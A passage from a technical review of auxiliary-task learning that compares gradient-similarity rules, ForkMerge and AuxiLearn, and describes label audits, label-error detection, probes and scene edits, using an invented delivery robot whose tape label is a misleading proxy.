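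The alloy study provides almost no evidence about label error, because it doesn't estimate how accurate the measurements were. Measuring resistivity and hardness twice on the same few hundred alloys would give such an estimate. It would also remove another difference between the tasks, since the current data for the two properties come from mostly different alloys.

### What a change of labels can reveal

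Even when researchers relabel their data, a change in a network's score can be hard to interpret. In *Tokamak-SI*, Chen, Garcia and colleagues (2026) combined labels from many earlier studies of the American tokamak DIII-D and tested older detectors on them. On its original labels, an ELM detector matched its published precision and recall of about 99%, but on the new labels its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.842. The old labels covered only periods selected around known ELMs, and the new ones were for a different task, so the drop does not mean the old labels were wrong. A confinement-mode classifier's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and the researchers could not explain why.

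To isolate the effect of errors in auxiliary labels, a researcher would have to correct those labels and change nothing else, as in the comparison suggested earlier for the machine-labelled indoor scenes. If performance still dropped, the cause could be the choice of tasks, unequal data or trouble with optimisation.

Relabelling a small sample takes less work, but it can only estimate how common the errors are and where they occur. It will also miss any bias that the second expert shares with the first. *Tokamak-SI* lets reviewers mark an event as uncertain and has reserved 50 discharges for a blind test, but it has not yet measured how well experts agree on one of its main categories. Relabelling would find almost nothing to correct in the advertising data or the robot's yellow-tape labels.

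## Warning signs measured during joint training

In the applied studies, researchers found negative transfer by training a second network without the auxiliary labels and comparing the two. Detecting it during training would give a designer time to lower the auxiliary weight or drop the target. The signals that take the least compute come from comparing the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses. Others come from trying an update and measuring its effect on the main task.

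Methods that choose the auxiliary weight using held-out data have avoided most negative transfer in their developers' experiments, while gradient comparisons have had mixed results. Both approaches can miss a target like the yellow-tape label, which helps in the training building but misleads elsewhere.

### Comparing the directions of two gradients

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed a rule that decides at every training step whether to use the auxiliary target. It has three steps:

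1. Compute the gradient of the main loss, $g$, and of the auxiliary loss, $a$, with respect to the shared encoder's parameters.
2. Take the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos(g, a) = g \cdot a \,/\, (\lVert g \rVert \lVert a \rVert)$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Update the encoder with $g + a$ if the cosine is zero or positive, and with $g$ alone if it is negative.

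Each head keeps learning from its own loss throughout. A second version of the rule multiplies $a$ by the cosine when it is positive, so a weakly aligned target has less influence. (The GCS correction in the advertising experiments comes from this work.)

Gradient projection, which PCGrad uses, is a milder remedy. Applied to the auxiliary gradient alone, it replaces a conflicting $a$ with

$$a - \frac{a \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

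Suppose the encoder has two parameters and the main gradient is (3, 4). The table shows what each method does with two auxiliary gradients: (5, 0), whose cosine with the main gradient is 0.6, and (−5, 0), whose cosine is −0.6. The estimated fall in the main loss is the learning rate, here 0.01, times the dot product of the update and the main gradient.

| Method | Update, agreeing pair | Fall in main loss | Update, conflicting pair | Fall in main loss |
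|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main gradient alone | (3, 4) | 0.25 | (3, 4) | 0.25 |
| Add both gradients | (8, 4) | 0.40 | (−2, 4) | 0.10 |
| Keep or drop | (8, 4) | 0.40 | (3, 4) | 0.25 |
| Scale by the cosine | (6, 4) | 0.34 | (3, 4) | 0.25 |
| Project the auxiliary gradient | (8, 4) | 0.40 | (−0.2, 6.4) | 0.25 |
| Project both (PCGrad) | (8, 4) | 0.40 | (−3.2, 6.4) | 0.16 |

In this example, adding the conflicting gradients still lowers the main loss, but more slowly. Projecting the auxiliary gradient to remove the conflict restores the full 0.25 decrease in the main loss, and the auxiliary target still trains the encoder. PCGrad also removes part of the main gradient, which makes sense if both tasks matter but slows the main task if only the main task matters.

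### What the convergence guarantee covers

An auxiliary target can help early and hurt later. Du and colleagues illustrate this with one parameter $\theta$, a main loss of $(\theta - 10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$ both losses pull $\theta$ upwards, but at $\theta = 5$ they pull in opposite directions. If training always adds the two gradients, $\theta$ settles at 5, where the main loss is 25. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the auxiliary gradient speeds up training until $\theta$ passes zero and is then dropped, so the main gradient takes $\theta$ to 10.

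Du and colleagues proved that their rule converges to a critical point of the main loss (where its gradient is zero) if the learning rate is small enough. This is because the rule never adds anything that points uphill on the main loss, so every update goes downhill until the main gradient vanishes. The result also holds when the auxiliary update is not the gradient of any loss.

This result does not rule out negative transfer. It concerns the training loss, and a deep network has many critical points that may differ in held-out performance, so an auxiliary target could still lead the network to a worse one. The auxiliary target can also slow training. Du and colleagues constructed a case in which the auxiliary gradient never pointed uphill but still pushed the parameters into a flat region. The proof uses exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. If the auxiliary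 gradient stays large while the main one shrinks, the learning rate also has to keep shrinking.

### Classifiers and imperfect teachers

Du and colleagues first tested the rule on pairs of ImageNet classes. The main task was to recognise one class in the pair among all other images, and the auxiliary task was to recognise the other. The cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two kinds of multihull boat, and mostly negative for dissimilar pairs, such as a traffic light and a python. Plain joint training on dissimilar pairs did worse than the single-task baseline throughout. The rule eventually brought accuracy back to the baseline, but it only started blocking the harm around step 15,000.

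In a second test, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits rotated. The table shows error rates averaged over ten runs, which typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

| Rotation of auxiliary digits | Single task | Joint training | Keep-or-drop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14% | 2.19% | 2.11% |
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
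| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

At 135°, the rule removed only about a third of the harm. The differences are small. The main task is the same in every row, so the variation in the single-task column gives a rough indication of the noise.

The reinforcement learning tests, in which the auxiliary target was the action a teacher policy would choose, come closer to a faulty auxiliary label. In 1,000 small grid worlds, Du and colleagues trained the teacher with rewards of 5 and 10 points, then removed the 10-point rewards before training the student. The teacher was then partly misaligned, because its advice often led to places that no longer held a reward. After 10,000 steps, the student scored slightly above 1 point without the teacher, about 1 point when it added the two gradients, and about 3 points with the cosine rule. But when the rewards had not changed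 and the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than adding the gradients, because noise in the estimated cosine made it discard good advice.

In one test on the Atari game Breakout, an agent learned from reward while also imitating a teacher policy whose training had stopped early. When it imitated the teacher throughout training, it learned quickly but levelled off below an agent trained on reward alone. Scaling the imitation loss by the cosine similarity between the imitation and reward gradients, and switching it off below a threshold, kept the fast start and avoided the low plateau. In another test, an agent learned Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man together with a teacher for Breakout only. It learned both games when the imitation loss was scaled, but learned one at the expense of the other when the losses were simply added.

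The signal in the Atari experiments seems to have been faint, judging by the settings. The threshold was a cosine of 0.02 in the first test and 0.01 in the second, and the agents used a running average that gave each new measurement a weight of only 0.1%. Such an average takes about 700 updates to reflect half of a sudden change in alignment.

### Looking ahead instead of comparing directions

A lookahead measure evaluates the main loss after an update. Du and colleagues started from this idea, since the ideal auxiliary weight at each step is the one that gives the lowest main loss after the update. Finding that weight exactly at every step would take too much computation, so they used the cosine instead. A lookahead that takes less computation compares the main loss after two separate updates from the same parameters, one with the auxiliary gradient and one without it.

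The two kinds of signal can disagree. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the main loss, a small auxiliary step with learning rate $\alpha$ and auxiliary weight $\lambda$ changes the main loss by approximately

$$-\alpha\lambda\, g \cdot a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\lambda^2\, a^\top H a$$

The cosine gives the sign of the first term only. If the errors in a numerical auxiliary label have zero mean, they leave the first term unchanged on average but enlarge the second, which raises the main loss wherever that loss curves upwards. So a noisy target can have a positive average cosine and still do harm at a high weight, as in the teacher-student model. A lookahead measure includes both terms, so the designer can use it to detect this harm by averaging it over enough updates.

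One step is still a short horizon. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, calculated what happens if a network has finished training on the main task and then trains to convergence again with a very small auxiliary weight. The held-out main loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_{\text{held-out}}}{d\lambda} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{held-out}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{aux}}$$

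where $H$ now holds the second derivatives of the training loss. (The printed formula has the gradient of the training loss in the last position, which would make the whole expression zero. The proof supports the version given here.) The ordinary cosine is undefined at this point, because the main training gradient is zero.

The inverse of $H$ matters because weights move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the held-out gradient is (1, 1), the auxiliary gradient is (2, −1), and the training loss has curvature 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The dot product of the gradients is +1, so a single auxiliary step lowers the held-out loss. But $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{aux}}$ is (0.2, −10), and its dot product with the held-out gradient is −9.8, so training to convergence with this target would raise the held-out loss.

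### ForkMerge

ForkMerge, the method of Jiang and colleagues, looks ahead over many steps and uses validation data. It copies the current network into two branches. One trains on the main loss alone and the other on the main and auxiliary losses together, both for a fixed number of steps. The method then blends the two sets of parameters,

$$\theta^* = (1 - \lambda^*)\,\theta_{\text{main}} + \lambda^*\,\theta_{\text{joint}}$$

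and picks the $\lambda^*$ between 0 and 1 that gives the best main-task performance on the validation data, usually by trying 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Both branches restart from the blended network, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

If each branch takes a single plain gradient step, blending is exactly the same as choosing an auxiliary weight. With the conflicting pair above, the branches move along (3, 4) and (−2, 4). A blend with $\lambda^* = 0.4$ moves along (1, 4), which is the main gradient plus 0.4 times the auxiliary gradient. Over many steps the equivalence is only approximate. Jiang and colleagues found that a very short interval gave short-sighted choices and a very long one risked blending networks that no longer combined well, so they tuned the interval on validation data.

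The method was tested on DomainNet, with paintings as a case of weak negative transfer and quick line sketches as a case of strong negative transfer. The table gives accuracy with each style in turn as the main task and the others as auxiliary tasks.

| Method | Paintings | Quick sketches | Average over six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 71.8% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Equal weights | 67.2% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
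| PCGrad | 68.2% | 50.4% | 63.3% |
| GCS | 67.6% | 56.6% | 62.3% |
| Joint pretraining, then main task alone | 72.7% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| ForkMerge | 73.5% | 73.0% | 71.1% |

The gradient methods barely reduced the harm, and GCS had a lower average than equal weights. ForkMerge improved results on paintings and returned to the baseline on quick sketches, where the best it can do is ignore the joint branch. It also avoided negative transfer in all 30 pairings of styles, including the 23 harmed at equal weights. Jiang and colleagues conclude that methods that group compatible tasks, such as that of Fifty and colleagues (2021), may discard a target that would help at a lower weight, because they compare tasks at equal weights.

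DomainNet has no separate validation set, so ForkMerge used a random half of the test set for validation. This favoured the method because the images used to guide training were as similar as possible to those used to evaluate it. A much simpler method, training on all styles first and then on the main one, also achieved about half of ForkMerge's average gain.

Jiang and colleagues also tracked 1 minus the network's average confidence in its preferred answer, which can be computed without labels for the test images. As the auxiliary weight increased, this measure fell and then rose for paintings, but rose from the start for quick sketches. The transfer gains moved in the opposite direction. A designer could compute the measure on unlabelled images from a new building, although a network that relies on tape might be confident and wrong there.

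### Learning the auxiliary weights

Navon and colleagues' AuxiLearn also uses held-out data but adjusts the loss weights by gradient descent. The main network trains on the weighted losses. Every few steps, the method estimates how a small change in each loss weight would affect the main loss on a small held-out set, and shifts the weights to lower that loss. In one experiment, a held-out set of about 20 images was enough.

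Tuning the auxiliary loss weights requires held-out data because, on the training data, an auxiliary loss can only hinder minimising the main loss. When Navon and colleagues tuned the weights on the training data instead, they shrank towards zero and the network reverted to single-task learning.

One experiment tested whether the learned weights respond to label noise in a regression task with 100 auxiliary targets. Each auxiliary target was the same linear function of the input as the main target, plus the absolute value of a random error. The error's variance was proportional to the target's number, from 1 to 100. Because the added errors were all positive, they biased the targets upward as well as making them noisy. If the first target's error had a standard deviation of 1 before taking the absolute value, the hundredth target was too high by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of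 6. The learned weights were lower for noisier targets.

These targets count as noisy rather than biased here, although all the errors were positive. In a separate two-dimensional example, the method learned to ignore an auxiliary target that followed a different linear function from the main task. Neither test included errors that depend on the input, like those of a detector that fails in dim corridors.

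Navon and colleagues ran a harder test on the bird photographs from the concept bottleneck experiments, with 312 visual attributes as auxiliary targets. They varied how many images per species had a species label. When only 5 or 10 did, every training image still had its attribute labels.

| Method | 5 per species | 10 per species | All, about 30 per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | 35.5% | 54.8% | 75.2% |
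| Equal weights | 41.5% | 55.4% | 70.2% |
| GCS | 42.6% | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| AuxiLearn, weighted sum of losses | 41.7% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| AuxiLearn, nonlinear combination | 47.1% | 59.0% | 74.9% |

The attributes helped when species labels were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful, which fits the trade-off between bias and variance. With the full dataset, every weighting method scored below the single-task baseline. The nonlinear version of AuxiLearn was within 0.3 points of the baseline, a gap smaller than the baseline's uncertainty. The weighted sum, which had ranked the 100 noisy targets by noise, scored more than 4 points below the baseline. Weights that correctly rank targets by noise may therefore still be too high overall.

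Both methods would take more work with the delivery robot. Jiang, Navon and their colleagues used fixed datasets, so they could check a network by running it on stored examples. Measuring a policy's validation score requires new trips, and comparing two ForkMerge branches would require enough trips to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### How well the signals predict the final result

Jiang and colleagues found little connection between gradient conflict and transfer gain. Starting from one partly trained network, they made many single updates with different batches and auxiliary weights. For each update, they recorded the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients and the change in validation performance relative to an update without the auxiliary gradient. Most pairs of gradients were almost at right angles, and negative transfer was sometimes more severe when the gradients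 agreed strongly. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a standard penalty on large weights. Such a penalty often conflicts with the main gradient but can improve held-out accuracy by reducing overfitting. Citing Kurin and colleagues (2022), they suggest that a conflicting auxiliary task can do the same.

However, ForkMerge measured success by the effect of a single step, which it describes as a noisy guide when arguing for its own longer interval. The experiment shows that the cosine poorly predicts the next validation score, but it does not directly test whether persistent conflict predicts the final one.

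*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that tasks with more gradient conflict early in training were optimised worse by several measures, including the sharpness of the solution. It remained unclear whether this worse optimisation explained performance on new data.

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) compared the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients with results at the end of training. The simulated agent was rewarded only for reaching a hidden platform in a walled pool, and its only landmark was a small poster. Liu and Borisyuk trained ten agents with each auxiliary target and measured cosines at eight checkpoints. To limit noise, they estimated the main gradient from batches 16 times as large as those used for training.

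The average cosines were close to zero and did not clearly relate to which targets helped. Predicting a category, such as which wall the agent was facing or which quarter of the pool it was in, still generally led to better final policies. Those targets also slowed early learning, so a designer who judged them by early reward would have rejected them. Liu and Borisyuk point out that an agent that rarely reaches the platform has little reward signal for an auxiliary gradient to align with, yet this is when an auxiliary target could be most useful.

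More recent evidence is more favourable. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used gradient similarity to choose which tasks to train together. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.10 avoided 77% of negative transfer cases and kept 85% of the helpful pairs. On artificial tasks with known similarity, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the true value, accounting for about 40% of the variation.

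The usefulness of such a filter depends on how common harm is. If the same rates applied to the 30 DomainNet pairings, the filter would keep about six of the seven harmless pairings and about five of the 23 harmful ones, so nearly half of the pairings it kept would be harmful.

Researchers also use the cosine to explain a design after the fact. In *FISHER* (2026), a system that identifies aquatic species, the cosine between the classification and segmentation gradients was often negative when both tasks trained the shared backbone freely. Blocking gradients at the boundaries between tasks made the cosine mostly positive, but better alignment alone does not show that the blocking improved accuracy.

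A persistently negative cosine is a reason to run a proper comparison with the single-task baseline, but a cosine near zero provides almost no information. For linear models, *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2026) estimates from data the auxiliary weight at which the auxiliary task goes from helping to hurting, so a designer may be able to calculate that weight instead.

### Labels that pass every check

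A biased label can pass a gradient check because the cosine is computed from gradients averaged over a whole batch. In an invented example, 95% of the robot's frames are bright and 5% are dark. In bright frames, the main and auxiliary gradients are both (1, 0). In dark frames, the main gradient is (0, 1), which would train the encoder to recognise dark stairwells, and the auxiliary gradient is (0, −1), because the detector labels those stairwells safe. The batch averages are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, −0.05), with a cosine of 0.99, so the rule adds them and the contributions from dark frames cancel. The cosine for the dark frames alone would be −1, so a designer who suspects a problem in a particular condition can compute the cosine on just those frames.

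The tape label is harder to detect because it agrees with the main target in the training building. In the earlier two-label example, tape and danger agree with probability $m$, so their correlation is $c = 2m - 1$. Suppose the two heads share one feature and use it with the same sign, and the feature starts with zero weight on both the camera's evidence of danger and the tape. The first main gradient is then proportional to $(1, c)$ and the first auxiliary gradient to $(c, 1)$, so their cosine is $2c/(1 + c^2)$.

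| Source of the data | Tape and danger agree | First cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Training building | 90% | 0.98 |
| Tape unrelated to danger | 50% | 0 |
| Tape mostly in safe places | 10% | −0.98 |

During training, the designer can see only the first row. The keep-or-drop rule would keep the tape gradient, and projection would leave it unchanged. If ForkMerge's joint branch had learned to use tape and its main-only branch had not, the joint branch would score higher on validation images from the same building, with 93% accuracy against 84%. AuxiLearn would raise the weight on the tape label, because doing so lowers the main loss on its held-out set. More validation data from that building would only make the wrong choice more likely.

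This argument follows from how the methods calculate their signals. None of the three teams tested it by training with a proxy and then breaking its correlation with the main target. The teacher experiment in the grid worlds doesn't test it either, because the main gradient there came from the world after the rewards had changed, so it could conflict with the outdated advice. The robot's main gradient comes from the building where tape still works, so it wouldn't produce that conflict.

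Gradient methods may help anyway. PCGrad did in Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of digits, but the reason is unclear, so a designer could not assume it would also help with tape.

Even a small labelled set from a building without tape would change the result. On that set, the branch that ignores tape would reach 84% accuracy and the branch that uses it 72%, so ForkMerge would favour the branch that ignores tape. The same data could lead AuxiLearn to lower the tape label's weight.

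## Checks on the labels and the encoder before a policy depends on them

Signals measured during training can miss a faulty label that looks helpful in the training building. The designer can check more directly by having people review a sample of the labels and by testing what the trained network responds to. Published experiments support some of these checks well, but others are only reasonable proposals.

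### How many labels to check

In a label audit, people label a sample of the robot's frames again, and the designer compares their answers with the recorded labels. If 20 of 400 randomly chosen frames turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2 points. (The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small proportions, runs from 3.3% to 7.6%.)

The same sample provides almost no information about how often the labels miss hazards. If 1% of frames show a hazard, 400 frames contain about four. If the recorded labels missed one of those four, the confidence interval for the miss rate is 5% to 70%. A detector that missed every hazard would still have an overall error rate of 1%. Estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points can take about 100 true hazards, which would require about 10,000 random frames. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the designer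 should count separate encounters with a hazard, not frames.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Skirzyński and colleagues had a simulated expert and a language model correct the concepts in their robot-sorting task, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the accuracy that perfect corrections would have added, but the language model's recovered only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping the two sets of answers for that concept alone also swapped the gains in accuracy.

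Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) audited four well-known image datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, and their results suggest three rules for the robot's audit. The first is to check frames with no recorded hazard, because the most common error in all four datasets was an unlabelled object. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, missing objects amounted to 8.4% of the original labels and wrong classes to only 0.1%.

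Auditors should not see the recorded label, because it can sway their choice. For kitchen objects, suggesting a class raised the share of annotators who chose it by about 17 percentage points, although the effect was absent in one of the driving datasets. A second set of labels still contains errors. Expert reviewers estimated that the original Cityscapes labels missed 11.1% of visible objects and that the new labels, made with several annotators per object, missed 3.8%.

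Auditors of the yellow-tape label should answer "Is there a hazard?" rather than "Is there tape?". They will then find every frame in the sample that shows tape without a hazard or a hazard without tape. This exposes the misalignment if the training building contains such frames.

### Stratified sampling

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 frames, 9,000 come from bright corridors and 1,000 from dim ones, and 1% of the frames in each group contain a hazard. The detector records 81 of the 90 bright hazards and 2 of the 10 dim ones, with no false alarms. Its overall error rate is 0.17%, yet it misses 80% of the hazards in dim corridors. A random sample of 400 frames would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no dim hazards.

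Stratified sampling divides the log into groups, called strata, and checks a larger share of the groups likely to contain errors. To form these groups, the designer needs a cue that does not depend on the detector, such as a building map, a record of hard braking or a second sensor. The recorded labels aren't enough, because the missed hazards are scattered among thousands of frames marked safe. The table uses a map of drops and forklift routes.

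| Stratum (invented) | Frames | Missed hazards | Frames checked | Missed hazards found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as hazard | 83 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| Recorded as safe, dim, near a mapped hazard | 60 | 7 | 60 | 7 |
| Recorded as safe, bright, near a mapped hazard | 240 | 8 | 120 | 4 |
| Recorded as safe, elsewhere | 9,617 | 2 | 137 | 0.03 |

The audit still checks 400 frames, but they now include about 94 true hazards instead of four. To estimate totals, the designer weights each finding by the inverse of the share of its stratum checked, so each missed hazard found in the half-checked stratum counts twice. The estimated miss rate is 78% in dim corridors (7 of 9) and 9% in bright ones (8 of 89). This difference is large enough to identify the target as biased.

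The last stratum remains uncertain because finding no missed hazards in 137 frames is compatible with a rate as high as 2.2%, or about 210 hazards, more than twice the number in the whole log. A better cue would reduce this uncertainty much faster than a somewhat larger sample.

### Automated searches for label errors

Software can rank frames by how suspicious their labels look, so that people check the most doubtful ones first. A widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from earlier ideas. It has three steps:

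1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels by cross-validation, so that every prediction comes from a model that did not train on that example.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if its predicted probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.

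The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This is plausible when annotators confuse leopards with jaguars, but *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) argues that it often fails because errors also depend on the particular example. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise treats human labelling errors as structured and predictable.

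Suppose the classifier exactly learns the detector's labelling rates in the invented log. It then predicts a hazard label with probability 0.9 for a bright hazard, 0.2 for a dim one and 0 for an empty corridor. The method sets its threshold at the average prediction over the 83 recorded hazards, which is 0.88. It therefore flags the nine missed bright hazards, which score 0.9, but not the eight missed dim hazards, which score 0.2.

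Running the method separately on dim frames would lower the threshold there to 0.2 and catch all eight. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) tested this remedy in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*. In their artificial dataset, 40% of the positive examples in a minority group had negative labels. Standard confident learning left that group with a higher rate of these errors than removing examples at random did. Separate models for each group did much better. On real posts that annotators had labeled for hate speech, separate models found more of the wrong labels with about the same precision.

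The remedy requires the designer to know which condition matters. It also fails if the hazards the detector catches look different from those it misses. If the detector finds dim hazards only beside lit signs, the classifier will predict a probability near 0 for other dim hazards, and neither version will flag them.

Newer methods are better but still miss many real errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detectors by reviewing as many examples as there were errors and measuring the share of errors that remained. The most consistent method averages the network's predicted probabilities over all rounds of training, then compares the average for the recorded label with the highest average among the other labels.

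| Dataset | Type of error | Share of labels wrong | Errors missed by the averaging method | Errors missed by a version of confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10N | Real | 9% | 23% | 37% |
| Clothing1M | Real | 38% | 28% | 38% |
| Food-101N | Real | 19% | 35% | 45% |

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning found only 42% of the wrong labels in a set of small chest X-rays, mainly because of how it sets its thresholds. The paper's method did better on pretrained networks, but its advantage shrank on networks trained from scratch. On Penquitt and colleagues' street scenes, ranking unmatched detections by the object detector's confidence worked best. It found 44% of the real errors, and 28% of its flags were correct.

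These searches therefore help the designer choose which frames to review, but a short list of flags does not mean the labels are good. The designer still needs the stratified sample to estimate how many errors remain.

### Four training runs

An audit can establish that labels are wrong, but not whether they harm the policy. For that, the designer can train the same agent in four ways:

- with no auxiliary head
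- with a detached head, which sends no gradient into the encoder
- with a head that learns shuffled labels, so that each frame carries the label of a randomly chosen frame
- with the full head and the real labels

The detached head should not change the main score, so a difference between the first two runs indicates a side effect of the code. For example, many programs clip the gradient norm over all parameters together, so the detached head's gradient can shrink the encoder's. The detached head's accuracy shows how well the main task's features already predict the hazard label.

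Comparing the score for shuffled labels with the score for the detached head measures the effect of an extra gradient that contains no information about the image. The full head's score minus the shuffled-label score measures the effect of the labels' content, and the full head's score minus the score with no head is the transfer gain. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of trips completed safely.

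| No head | Detached | Shuffled | Full | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 69 | 76 | The content of the labels helps |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | The head provides no benefit at this weight |
| 70 | 70 | 64 | 65 | The extra gradient does harm, so a lower weight may help |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 63 | The content of the labels does harm |
| 70 | 65 | 64 | 66 | The code has a side effect that needs fixing first |

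Shuffling is an imperfect control because it can underestimate how much a head that learns something disturbs the encoder. The auxiliary gradient reaches the encoder through the head's weights, which may end up near zero if the head cannot predict its labels. It also helps to shuffle labels only among frames with the same lighting, which keeps the link between brightness and the label but removes the label's other links to the frame. If a head trained on unshuffled labels does no better than this variant, the encoder may be learning little more than brightness from it.

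Researchers have tested parts of this four-way comparison. Khanal and Kanan's fully corrupted helper task resembles the shuffled run, and Skirzyński and colleagues identified harm by retraining a network without its concept loss. The full comparison is a proposal, and the interpretation of each pattern is based on reasoning about gradients.

### Telling a difference from chance

All four versions should use the same set of random seeds, so that runs with the same seed begin with the same encoder weights and building layouts. Adding a head can break this match by drawing extra random numbers, so each component needs its own random number generator.

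The designer then subtracts the scores seed by seed. For $n$ seeds with an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.26 for ten seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, and matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends 4.3 points either way. With unrelated seeds it would extend about 5.6 points. A 5-point loss would therefore stand out from chance only with matched seeds. Reinforcement learning may weaken this advantage, because two agents that start alike soon collect different data.

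Skirzyński and colleagues used ten seeds and paired tests of this kind. The calculation assumes that the differences are roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful when an agent either learns or stalls. In the VizDoom experiment, for example, six of ten baseline runs stalled. When the assumption is doubtful, the designer can instead count how often the full head scores lower than its matched baseline. Nine losses out of ten would be unlikely by chance (about 2%), but eight would not be unusual (about 11%).

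A head may still be harmful even if the measured difference could be due to chance. An average loss of 1 point with a margin of error of 4.3 is compatible with a true loss of more than 5 points. The designer should decide in advance what loss is acceptable and keep the head only if the interval excludes any larger loss. The baseline also has to work properly. Wang and colleagues say that their early results were inconsistent because they had not trained their agents effectively.

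### Probes and what they can establish

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the scene from the features of a frozen encoder. For the robot, the designer would train one probe for real danger, another for tape and perhaps a third for lighting, then train the same probes on an encoder that was trained without the head and compare the results. If danger is harder to predict from the encoder trained with the head, and tape is easier, the head may have suppressed a feature that the policy needs.

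Rare hazards and correlated cues can make the comparison misleading. If hazards appear in 1% of frames, a probe that labels every frame safe is 99% accurate, so the designer should compute accuracy separately on hazardous and safe frames and average the two. If tape and danger agree 90% of the time, a probe for danger can be 90% accurate on features that represent only tape. The designer should therefore also score the probe separately on frames where tape and danger disagree, because a probe that relies entirely on tape would get all of them wrong.

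The main objection to probes is that a network may not use a property that a probe can recover. Skirzyński and colleagues found this in one of the concept-based networks they tested on images of robots, some of which had types of foot absent from the training images. A probe trained on the features of robots with these new types of foot recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, yet the network made little use of that information. Probes trained only on familiar types of foot were between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones, so the features contained the foot shape in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could not reliably recover. For the delivery robot, a probe trained in one building and tested in another would be more informative than one trained and tested in the same building.

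A common response to doubts about probing is to add a control task. The designer gives each location in the building a random yes-or-no label, the same for every frame taken there, and trains an identical probe to predict it. If the probe is 90% accurate for danger and 88% for the random labels, it can memorise arbitrary labels, so its accuracy for danger is weak evidence that the features represent danger. A simpler probe that scored 86% for danger and 55% for the random labels would provide better evidence.

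The control task helps rule out a probe that has memorised the answer, but it can't show that the value function or the policy uses the feature.

### Changing the tape and leaving the hazard alone

The designer can find out what the value function uses by changing the scene. The full test uses four versions of each location, covering every combination of drop or no drop and tape or no tape. A simulator can produce all four. In a real building, the designer can photograph a stairwell and an empty corridor, each before and after putting up tape, and feed the images to the network while the robot stands still.

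The test should use moments when a drop changes the value. A drop hardly changes the value for a robot that reliably turns away, so the robot in this invented example is moving too fast to stop. It will earn 5 if the floor ahead is clear and lose 10 if there is a drop.

| Scene | True value | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, no tape | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Clear floor, tape | 5 | 3 | −7 |
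| Drop, no tape | −10 | −8 | 2 |
| Drop, tape | −10 | −9 | −9 |

Adding tape lowers the estimate by 1 in network A and by 11 in network B. Adding a drop lowers it by 12 in A and by 2 in B. Network B would therefore predict a good outcome as the robot approached a drop that wasn't marked with tape.

If every drop in the training building has tape and nothing else does, only the first and last rows occur there. The two networks give identical estimates in both rows, so their average error is the same, and no amount of validation data from that building would distinguish them. Probes might not distinguish them either, because both encoders could represent tape and drops clearly while the value heads use that information differently.

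The spurious score used by Hu and colleagues measures a similar kind of reliance from gradients. Computing it takes less work than staging scenes, but it measures the response to very small changes in a feature, whereas tape is either present or absent.

An edit can also disturb a network for reasons unrelated to tape, such as a blurred patch left where the tape was. Skirzyński and colleagues ran a control for a similar problem. When they gave networks trained on automatically produced concepts the correct concept values, accuracy usually fell. They then converted each network's own concept probabilities to yes-or-no predictions without correcting any, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The networks had relied on extra information in the probabilities, which any replacement would remove. A comparable control for the robot is to add or erase a blue stripe the same size as the tape. The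 network would count as relying on tape only if it responded much more strongly to the tape edit than to the stripe edit.

### An order of checks for the delivery robot

The designer can check the labels first, because this requires no trained agent, and leave the checks that need many training runs until last. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the designer should choose their own before looking at any results.

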